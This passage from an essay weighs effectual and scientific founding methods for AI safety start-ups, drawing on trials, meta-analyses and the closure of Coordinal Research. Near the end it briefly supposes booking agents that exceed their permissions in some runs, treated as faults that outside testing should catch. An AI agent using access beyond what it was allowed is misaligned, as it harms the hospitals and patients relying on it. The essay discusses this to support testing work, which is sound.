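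The comparison of outside funding is weak evidence, since a project that closes after three months has had less time to raise any. The later follow-up is better. After about five years, the difference in stopping had disappeared, and the control founders had abandoned more of their projects. Trained founders had thought of more new ideas, a larger share of their projects had become ventures, and the projects they had kept were more likely to still be active.

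So the training seems mainly to have brought forward decisions that many founders would have reached anyway. This would be valuable in AI safety if timelines are short. But deciding earlier depends on the founder finding out early that her idea is bad. Hunt, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Pivot, persist or perish*, criticize the approach for having "extraordinarily tight boundary conditions". In AI safety, the hardest condition to meet is probably fast feedback. A founder can quickly learn whether developers want her tool, but not whether it will help to prevent a disaster.

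### Scientific founders compared with effectual founders

Messinese (2022), in *Essays on predictive and non-predictive strategies*, reports the first randomized trial to include a group trained in effectuation. He randomly assigned 308 early-stage Italian start-ups to scientific training (102), effectual training (105), or a control group (101). All three groups attended eight online sessions totaling 24 hours between October 2020 and February 2021. Research assistants then collected data about every six weeks until December 2021.

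About 70% of the training was the same for everyone and covered the business model canvas, interviews, surveys and basic tests. Instructors spent the rest teaching the scientific group to state theories and test hypotheses, and the effectual group to set an affordable loss, get early commitments from partners and make use of unexpected events. Control founders relied on their own intuition.

In the fifth session, all three groups learned to interpret feedback. Instructors taught the scientific founders to set a threshold before looking at the results and to score how informative each test had been. They taught the effectual founders to ask whether the people who gave the feedback could join the venture, and to weigh bad news against their affordable loss.

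Messinese describes a founder from each group. Talia's founder planned an online marketplace for sustainable fashion from small Italian brands. She surveyed potential customers, ran A/B tests and interviewed some of the brands. She gave up the idea after learning that young customers were less interested than she had expected and trusted existing shops, and that many brands already had their own websites. Kora's founder wanted to sell tailor-made swimwear. She decided how much time and money she could lose, persuaded her aunt, a dressmaker, to sew the first pieces, and talked an influencer into joining. Potential customers gave her harsh feedback and she couldn't sell the collection, but she continued because she hadn't reached the limit she had set. Her business was still operating when Messinese wrote.

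Eighty-nine of the start-ups (29%) abandoned their ideas. Effectual founders were 9.2 percentage points less likely to stop than scientific founders and 4.8 points less likely than the control group. On average, they also stopped about five weeks later than scientific founders. By these estimates, roughly a third of the scientific group, 29% of the control group and a quarter of the effectual group stopped. The scientific group stopped only 3.3 points more often than the control group, and the evidence for that difference is weak (*p* = 0.079).

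Scientific founders earned about €3,500 more than effectual founders and €3,700 more than the control group. Effectual and control founders earned about the same. Average revenue was under €2,900, and most start-ups earned nothing.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- The gap between scientific and effectual founders amounts to about eight or nine start-ups. For two groups of about 100, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 12 points. Messinese reports a much smaller margin of error, but he calculated it by grouping founders by instructor and type of training. With four instructors, each comparison has only eight such groups, and this method tends to overstate certainty when there are so few.
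- Instructors encouraged the effectual founders to keep exploring after bad news as long as they stayed within their limits. So the lower rate of stopping partly shows that they followed instructions. It doesn't show that they were wrong to continue.
- Messinese observed the founders for just over a year. Effectual founders who had not yet spent their affordable loss may have stopped later. He suggests that they might also do better in the long term, but he has no data on this.
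- The trial took place during the pandemic. Lockdowns made it harder to meet potential partners, which probably hurt the effectual method more than the scientific one.
- Arnaldo Camuffo and Alfonso Gambardella, who helped to develop the scientific approach, supervised the thesis, and the research team wrote the training for all three groups. Advocates of effectuation might have taught it differently.

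Even so, this is the most direct comparison of the two methods, and the direction of the result makes sense. Affordable loss sets the point at which a founder must stop, but it gives her no reason to stop earlier. If the researchers' idea is clearly hopeless after five weeks, their cap still allows them to spend another $80,000 or so on it. Their stage targets would stop them after three months, but they could find out sooner by running a test.

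### A test with ten developers

The researchers believe there is a 30% chance that AI developers really want outside tests of their agents. They offer a free trial to ten developers, and decide beforehand that the test is a success if at least three accept. They estimate that they would pass 80% of the time if the demand is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. (This is roughly what they would get if each developer said yes 38% of the time when demand is real and 12% of the time when it isn't.)

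They can then use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence. The chance that demand is real and they pass is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that it isn't real and they pass anyway is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If they pass, the probability of real demand is

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 0.77, or 77%.

If they fail, it is

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63) = 0.09, or 9%.

They will pass about 31% of the time. This test costs little and could change their minds in either direction within a month. It will sometimes mislead them, because one in five real markets would fail it.

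Setting the threshold in advance is important. Suppose only one developer accepts, and the researchers decide afterwards that one is enough. They would get at least one acceptance about 72% of the time even if there were no real demand, so passing this test would raise their belief in real demand only from 30% to 37%. Exactly one acceptance out of ten should instead lower it to about 5%.

The result also depends on politeness, since some developers might accept a free trial as a favour. The table compares three tests, each with invented probabilities and a 30% starting belief.

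| Test | Chance of passing if demand is real | Chance of passing if it isn't | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Free trial, polite developers | 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| One developer pays $10,000 | 50% | 2% | 91% | 18% |

Asking for money makes a pass much more convincing, because few people pay $10,000 out of politeness. This is a good argument, in terms a scientific founder would accept, for Bhuwania and Sarasvathy's preference for commitments over opinions. But the researchers learn less from a failure, since many developers who want the tests would not pay two strangers that much. Commitments are therefore better for deciding to continue than for deciding to stop. The researchers could use the free trial to look for early signs of failure and ask for payment later.

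Sarasvathy (2024), in *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*, also considers the scientific and effectual methods together, and a founder can use both. They differ mainly after a failure, when a scientific founder lowers her belief in the idea and an effectual founder asks the people who refused what they would have accepted. A founder who does both has to treat the answer as a new idea with its own low starting probability, or she will end up rescuing the old one.

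The researchers shouldn't run the test if no result would change their decision. If they value a successful organization at $100,000 and the next stage costs $30,000, they should continue only if they think its chance of success is above 30%. A failed test would lower their estimate to 9%, so they would stop. But if they value success at $1 million because they think it would help to prevent a catastrophe, they should continue at anything above 3%, so they would carry on whatever the developers said. People can use high stakes to justify ignoring a bad result, just as they can use them to justify any loss, so the researchers should either make the test strict enough to stop them or admit that they have already decided.

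### How Coordinal Research stopped

In May 2026 Ronak Mehta published a postmortem of Coordinal Research, which had aimed to build a platform for automated safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment, and the system would write the code, run it and report the results. Mehta reasoned that AI would soon speed up research anyway, so it would be better if safety research sped up first.

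Mehta began in the autumn of 2024, after leaving a job in machine learning, and went through Catalyze's incubator. He and Thibodeau applied for grants without success, and in April 2025 an investor who had once turned them down agreed to invest $125,000. Mehta and Thibodeau separated that October. Mehta found another co-founder in November, and they separated in late January 2026.

Mehta then tried two last things. He raised his system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, using roughly $30,000 of computing. A score of 1 matches METR's reference solution. He also built an app intended for anyone to use, but when he showed it to a friend in mid-February, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta was burned out and decided not to continue without funding. In April, Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called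 Open Philanthropy, turned down his request for $1 million, citing his lack of research experience.

Mehta set a limit only after more than a year of work. A funder who saw a demonstration in early 2025 had already advised him to improve the interface. If he had asked five safety researchers that summer to run one experiment each without his help, he would have received much of February's bad news about eight months earlier. He thinks he should have shown people his work sooner and produced the RE-Bench results six to ten months earlier.

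Another of his conclusions challenges affordable loss. He thinks a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because it keeps the founder trying without giving her enough to succeed. More than half of the $125,000 had to go to computing and contractors, and the rest would have paid two people in the San Francisco area for six months at most. He now thinks he and Thibodeau were too careful with the money.

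An advocate of effectuation could answer that Mehta chose a project too large for his means. The RE-Bench work cost about $30,000 and took a month, and it was the part that went well. That is reasonable, but a founder who always chooses work that fits her budget will never build some of the things the field may need. Mehta's experience suggests that a founder should work out the least money she needs to finish a project, and refuse offers that fall well short of it unless she can do something smaller that is useful in itself.

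He says he also found it hard to change direction in response to feedback, because he cared about the platform and not about having an organization. He had learned that investors mainly wanted security software. Mehta regrets refusing a much smaller compromise, which was to give a potential funder an estimate of how much his work would reduce risk. A rough estimate would have taken very little effort. Turning Coordinal into a security company would have meant giving up its purpose, so closing was probably the better choice.

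Arkose faced a similar choice in 2025. Its staff had held one-to-one calls with 311 professionals to interest them in AI safety, and 78% of them said the first call had sped up their involvement. Every major funder it approached declined, and it closed rather than drastically change its work to appeal to them. An organization with a fixed purpose has fewer ways to change course than an ordinary start-up, so its founders should expect to stop more often.

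Coordinal also lost ground because AI improved so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run software, and it soon did much of what Mehta's early system did. By the time he published his RE-Bench scores, newer models matched or beat them. In *Retrospective*, the founder of AISafety.com, a start-up that tried to contribute to alignment, also gives the rapid progress of language models as a main reason it failed. A founder who caps her losses gets no warning of this, because she may still have plenty of money when her work stops being useful.

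The two researchers could add a check to their stage reviews. Every three months, they would spend a day finding out whether a developer's free tool or a better-funded group now catches the same faults in the same agents. If so, they would stop, even if the hospital was happy and they had $60,000 left under the cap. They would then give their test tasks and records to whoever is doing the work, leaving out anything an attacker could use. The handover will be much easier if they have kept the records in order from the start, since Mehta's experience suggests that founders who stop are often too tired to organize them afterwards.

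## Judging whether effectuation improves results

Effectual training did not raise founders' revenue in Messinese's trial, but that was a single trial. Most of the evidence comes from observational studies, in which researchers ask founders or managers how they make decisions, score the answers for effectual and causal logic, and compare the scores with the firms' performance. These studies mostly find that firms with effectual founders do slightly better, but they are much less able than a trial to show that effectuation is the reason.

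### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) pooled data on 9,897 new ventures from articles in one journal. According to *Entrepreneurial Effectuation* (Perry, Chandler and Markova, 2012), it used 48 studies published between 1985 and 2007, probably none of which had set out to measure effectuation. Read and colleagues therefore matched the variables in those studies to Sarasvathy's principles.

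Ventures did better when their founders had more knowledge and experience, knew more people, worked with partners, or made use of unexpected events. The link between affordable loss and performance was negative but not statistically significant.

The result on means is weaker evidence for effectuation than it seems, because founders with more knowledge and contacts would probably do better whichever logic they used. The bird-in-hand principle advises founders to start from the means they already have, and a count of a founder's contacts doesn't show whether she started from them or from a goal.

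Later meta-analyses could draw on studies that measured effectuation directly. Chen, Liu and Chen (2021), in *The effectiveness of effectuation*, found that it generally goes with better performance, especially in older firms, high-tech industries and emerging countries. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of decision-making styles*, pooled 31 studies with a combined sample of 11,600 and found that both effectuation and causation went with better performance, with a slightly stronger link for effectuation.

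The most useful figure comes from *Insights into the effectuation entrepreneurial approach of small artisan entrepreneurs in Thailand*, a doctoral thesis by Supamontri that combines 116 correlations from 39 papers. The average correlation between effectuation and performance is 0.235, on a scale from −1 to 1. If both follow bell curves, a founder in the top half for effectuation has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 42% for a founder in the bottom half. That advantage would be useful to founders if effectuation caused it.

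The 116 correlations are not all independent, since a single study of 407 firms supplied ten of them. "Performance" is also a loose category, since Supamontri counts a correlation with founders' career motives under innovation. *Decoding evidence-based entrepreneurship* (2024), a review of meta-analysis methods in this field, suggests improvements in seven areas, including quality checks and the treatment of differences between studies.

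*Effectuation and Causation Decision-Making*, a smaller meta-analysis of 12 studies, found a negligible effect (−0.03, *p* = 0.82). It concludes that both logics can improve performance. But if the figure compares one logic with the other, it could be close to zero whether both helped or neither did.

### Angel investors and research projects

*Prediction and control under uncertainty* (Wiltbank, Read and colleagues, 2009) is a study of 121 angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, and the 1,038 investments they had made. The study used questions about a scenario to find out whether each investor stressed prediction or control. Perry and colleagues report that those who stressed control had fewer failures without having fewer very large successes. This is more impressive than a low failure rate alone, which an investor could achieve by avoiding anything unusual.

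But the investors answered the questions after they had invested. An investor whose companies did well may come to believe that people can shape events, while one whose companies collapsed may decide that she should have forecast the market better. The investors also held more than eight companies each on average, while a founder has only one.

According to their abstract in the *Effectuation Publications Library*, Brettel, Mauer and colleagues (2012) tested whether effectuation suits highly innovative corporate research and development projects and causal logic suits less innovative ones. They developed their questions with 123 projects and then used them on another 400.

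Küpper and Burkhart's *Effectuation in the Context of R&D Projects*, an earlier conference paper, has the same sample sizes and gives the results for each principle. It measures projects by their efficiency, including whether they met the schedule and budget, and by their output, including what the company learned and how valuable the result seemed. The table shows these results beside those of Read and colleagues. A figure of 0.25 means that a project one standard deviation closer to the better logic scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

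| Principle | New ventures (Read and colleagues) | Highly innovative projects | Less innovative projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in hand | Better results | No clear difference | Causal logic better on output (0.24) |
| Affordable loss | No clear link | Effectual logic better on efficiency (0.25, weak evidence) | Causal logic better on efficiency (0.25, weak evidence) |
| Crazy quilt | Better results | Effectual logic better on output (0.14) | No clear difference |
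| Lemonade | Better results | Effectual logic better on output (0.23), causal logic on efficiency (0.28) | Effectual logic better on output (0.11, weak evidence) |
| Pilot in the plane | No result | Effectual logic better on efficiency (0.19) | Causal logic better on efficiency (0.22, not significant) |

"Weak evidence" here means a *p*-value between 0.05 and 0.09, which many researchers would not count as a finding.

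Working with committed partners and making use of surprises have the best record. In highly innovative projects, however, teams that treated surprises as opportunities produced better output, while teams that quickly overcame them ran more efficient projects. A company can often tolerate a late project that turns out well, but the two researchers have nine months of savings, so a late success might not help them.

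On less innovative projects, where a team is modestly improving something that already exists, setting fixed targets seems to work better than asking what the team could do with the means it has.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most recent studies use a questionnaire that Chandler, DeTienne and colleagues published in 2011. Founders rate how far they agree with statements such as "We experimented with different products and/or business models."

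Chandler and colleagues found that founders who agreed with one causal statement tended to agree with the others, as expected if a single habit of mind produced those answers. The effectual statements instead split into four groups: experimentation, affordable loss, flexibility and precommitments (agreements with partners). Answers about precommitments also correlated with the causal answers. Two different models of how these parts fit together matched the data equally well, and the questionnaire has no section on starting from the means a founder already has.

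Perry and colleagues defend a single effectuation score by comparing it to the United Nations human development index, which combines health, education and income even though a country can be strong on one and weak on another. The defence is reasonable, but an average is hard to interpret when the parts can differ. A founder who scores 7 out of 7 on affordable loss and flexibility and 1 on the other two parts averages 4, the same as a founder who scores 4 on all four.

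Supamontri found that overall effectuation scores have a stronger link with performance than the separate parts do. This could suggest that the principles work best together, as Sarasvathy would expect, but simple addition could also produce it. If four unrelated habits each have a correlation of 0.12 with performance, their total has a correlation of

4 × 0.12 / √4 = 0.24.

None of the habits needs to strengthen any other for this to happen.

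Some statements are also true only of founders who succeeded. One is that the founders tried different approaches "until we found a business model that worked". Founders who tried ten approaches without success can't truthfully agree, although they experimented more than most. Similarly, a firm that experiments with its products will probably rate itself as innovative, which may be one reason Supamontri found a stronger link with innovation than with financial results.

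The rival questionnaires rest on different assumptions about whether the two logics are opposites. Küpper and Burkhart paired each effectual statement with a causal one, so a project could score as more effectual only by scoring as less causal. Perry and colleagues think this is a mistake. They compare the two logics to satisfaction and dissatisfaction, which people can feel at the same time. For example, the two researchers could cap their losses at $90,000 and still estimate the expected return of each option under the cap.

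Finally, founders answer from memory, and they may recall luck, or money raised from a friend, as a deliberate strategy. Perry and colleagues recommend asking founders often, about recent events, and checking the answers against documents and other people's accounts. Most questionnaires can't do this because founders fill them in once.

### Why effectual founders might do better or worse

Surveys reach only firms that still exist, which affects the results for some principles more than others. Suppose two ventures fail, one after losing $30,000 because its founder set a limit, and the other after losing $300,000. The limit helped the first founder a great deal, but the survey would include neither founder. If affordable loss mainly makes failure cheaper, a survey of surviving firms will find no benefit even when the principle works perfectly. The lack of a link between affordable loss and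 performance is therefore weak evidence against the principle, though it is good evidence against expecting affordable loss to make a venture grow.

Performance can also affect how founders make decisions. Partners want to join a firm that is doing well, so success can produce commitments, which makes effectuation look better than it is. Two other effects make it look worse. A founder whose first idea worked has no need to experiment, and one who is running out of money starts to think hard about what she can afford to lose.

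Founders also choose between planning and effectuation to suit their circumstances. Suppose that in stable markets, 80 of 100 founders plan and 20 use effectuation, while in uncertain markets, 20 of 100 plan and 80 use effectuation. Suppose also that effectuation raises the chance of success by five percentage points in both kinds of market.

| | Planners who succeed | Effectual founders who succeed |
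|---|---|---|
| Stable markets | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Uncertain markets | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Both together | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

A researcher who ignored the type of market would conclude that effectuation lowers the chance of success by 19 percentage points. Perry and colleagues criticize the field studies up to 2012 for not measuring uncertainty. Wiltbank and colleagues, for example, accounted for investors' general appetite for risk, which is different from uncertainty.

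Random assignment avoids most of these problems, so one good trial should count for more than dozens of surveys. The trial and the surveys may not conflict, because Messinese taught effectuation to beginners over eight sessions, while the surveys describe habits founders may have acquired over many years. But the two researchers are also beginners, so the trial is the better guide for them.

### Using both logics

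If the two logics are not opposites, a founder can score high on both. Smolka et al. (2016) surveyed 1,453 entrepreneurs to see how the logics relate to performance, and reported that they reinforce each other, so a founder gains more from planning if she also works effectually. But this is survey evidence, and energetic, well-organized founders may do more of everything and also run better firms.

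Sarasvathy originally expected founders to rely on effectuation early and to plan more as the market became predictable. Two of the case studies that Perry and colleagues review fit this account. One covers CarMax, a used-car chain that began inside the electronics retailer Circuit City. A researcher coded more than 60% of the reasoning from its concept stage as effectual, and the share fell in later stages. In the other, the founders of a graduate programme in Croatia also moved from effectual to causal reasoning. Both were retrospective studies of successful projects, so the people involved may have remembered the early stages as more open than they were.

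Reymen and colleagues (2015) followed 385 decisions in nine technology ventures and found that founders combined the two logics, shifting their emphasis back and forth over time. Chen and colleagues found that effectuation is more strongly linked to performance in older firms, which also suggests that it is useful after a firm's start. By next spring, the two researchers might be planning their hospital tests carefully, and then need effectual methods again when a new kind of agent appears.

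In her 2024 book, Sarasvathy describes effectuation as an entrepreneurial method that "complements" the predictive techniques of the scientific method. But that description doesn't specify when a founder should switch from one to the other.

### When a founder should plan more

A founder should rely more on planning when she can state the goal exactly, when she has records of similar work, or when a mistake would be hard to undo.

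A legal deadline gives the two researchers an exact goal. European duties for high-risk AI systems begin on December 2, 2027. Suppose a company wants the researchers to test its system before then. Its lawyers will take four months to approve a contract, the tests will take three months, and the company needs two months to repair any faults, so talks have to start by March 2, 2027. The researchers can find that date only by working backwards from the goal, and they might easily miss it if they waited to see who approached them. Since lawmakers have already postponed these duties once, the researchers should plan the work early but hire nobody for it until the contract is signed.

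A large hire is hard to undo. A third tester on a one-year contract at $8,000 a month would cost $96,000, which is more than the researchers' whole cap. A freelance tester might charge $600 a day, so the employee is cheaper only if the researchers need more than 96,000 / 600 = 160 days of work in the year. They could forecast that demand fairly well from signed contracts. If contracts and firm promises don't add up to 160 days, they should use the freelancer and accept the higher daily price.

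A repeatable service gives them records. After testing ten booking agents, they will know how long a test takes, how often it overruns and what customers pay. In terms of Sarasvathy's urns, they have drawn enough balls to estimate the odds, so they can set a standard price, a schedule and a written procedure. The procedure also lets people compare two hospitals' agents, which they couldn't do if the researchers improvised a different test for each. They should keep experimenting, but on new types of agent and not in the middle of a standard test.

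### Revenue, survival and growth do not measure risk

Suppose that effectuation really does raise a firm's revenue. An AI safety founder would still need to know whether revenue goes with reduced risk in her field. Say that the correlation between effectuation and revenue is 0.235 and the correlation between an AI safety organization's revenue and the risk it reduces is 0.3. If effectuation affects risk only through revenue, its correlation with risk reduction is

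0.235 × 0.3 = 0.07,

which is close to nothing. If effectuation also affects risk in other ways, such as by letting partners change the goal, the two correlations permit almost any answer, from about −0.86 to almost 1. Even perfect business studies would therefore leave the founder's main question open.

Survival is no better as a measure. Arkose's closure doesn't show that its calls were useless. An organization that hands its tests to a stronger group and shuts down may have done its job well, but it would count as a failure in a survey of survival rates. A testing company could also survive for twenty years by avoiding anything that upset its customers.

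Growth shows that an organization can attract people and money, but it can grow by hiring good testers away from a more useful group, which can leave the field as a whole worse at finding faults. Innovation, which has the strongest link with effectuation in Supamontri's thesis, could even be a bad sign in a safety organization. A company that sells increasingly inventive training tasks would score highly on innovation while making agents more capable.

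The researchers still need to track their revenue, because an organization that runs out of money stops reducing risk. They should treat revenue as a condition for staying open and judge their work by other means.

### Measures for the two researchers

The researchers could start by counting decisions that changed because of their tests. Their second stage already requires one such decision, but a hospital manager might politely call the results helpful and then do nothing. Before she sees any results, they can ask her to write down what the hospital plans to do with its booking agent over the next three months, then compare her plan with what the hospital did. They would count a change only if they could name the person who made it and the date, such as the day the IT manager removed the agent's power to cancel appointments. If they report twelve faults and the hospital makes one change,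 they would record one change.

They also need to know whether their findings are correct. They could give an outside tester the same tasks and agent version and count how many of the faults the tester reproduces. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the number of runs matters. If an agent exceeds its permissions in 20% of runs, a tester who tries ten times has an 11% chance of never seeing it (0.8¹⁰). With 21 runs, the chance falls below 1%.

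Reproduction does not reveal the faults the researchers missed. To estimate the number of missed faults, an engineer at the hospital could plant 20 faults in a test copy of the agent without telling the researchers where they are. If the researchers find 17, their catch rate is 85%, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be between 64% and 95%. They should publish that range with any report that an agent has passed.

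The hardest thing to measure is what would have happened without the researchers. The company that sells the booking agent has its own engineers, who may already know about some of the faults. Before the company sees the results, the researchers could ask it to send the law lecturer a list of the faults it knows about. Suppose the researchers report 40 faults, 15 of which are on the list, and the company repairs ten of the other 25. The researchers can claim credit for at most ten repairs, because the company might later have found some of those faults itself.

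A lottery would give better evidence. If eight hospitals ask for tests and the researchers can manage only four in the next three months, they can draw lots to decide who goes first. At the end of the three months, they count how many hospitals in each group have restricted their agent's permissions. If all four tested hospitals have done so and none of the others has, luck alone would produce that result 1.4% of the time (one in 70 possible draws). If the split is three to one, luck would produce a result at least that favorable 24% of the time, so the evidence would be weak. If a test found a fault that endangered patients, the researchers would need to warn all eight hospitals at once, which would spoil the comparison.

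The researchers might improve any of these numbers without doing better work. They could report one fault as five, or choose customers who were about to change their agents anyway. The law lecturer could discourage this by checking a few claims at random every three months and publishing any that fail.

Good results on all these measures would show that the researchers prevent accidents with today's booking agents. But they started because they were worried about much more powerful systems, so they also need to find out whether their skills carry over to those. Each time a developer releases a more capable agent, they could write down, before testing it, which known faults they expect to find and how often. If their predictions are more accurate than those of someone who hasn't done the tests, they are learning something about how these failures change as agents improve. If their predictions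 are no better after four or five releases, they should stop counting repaired booking errors as progress on the risks from more powerful systems.
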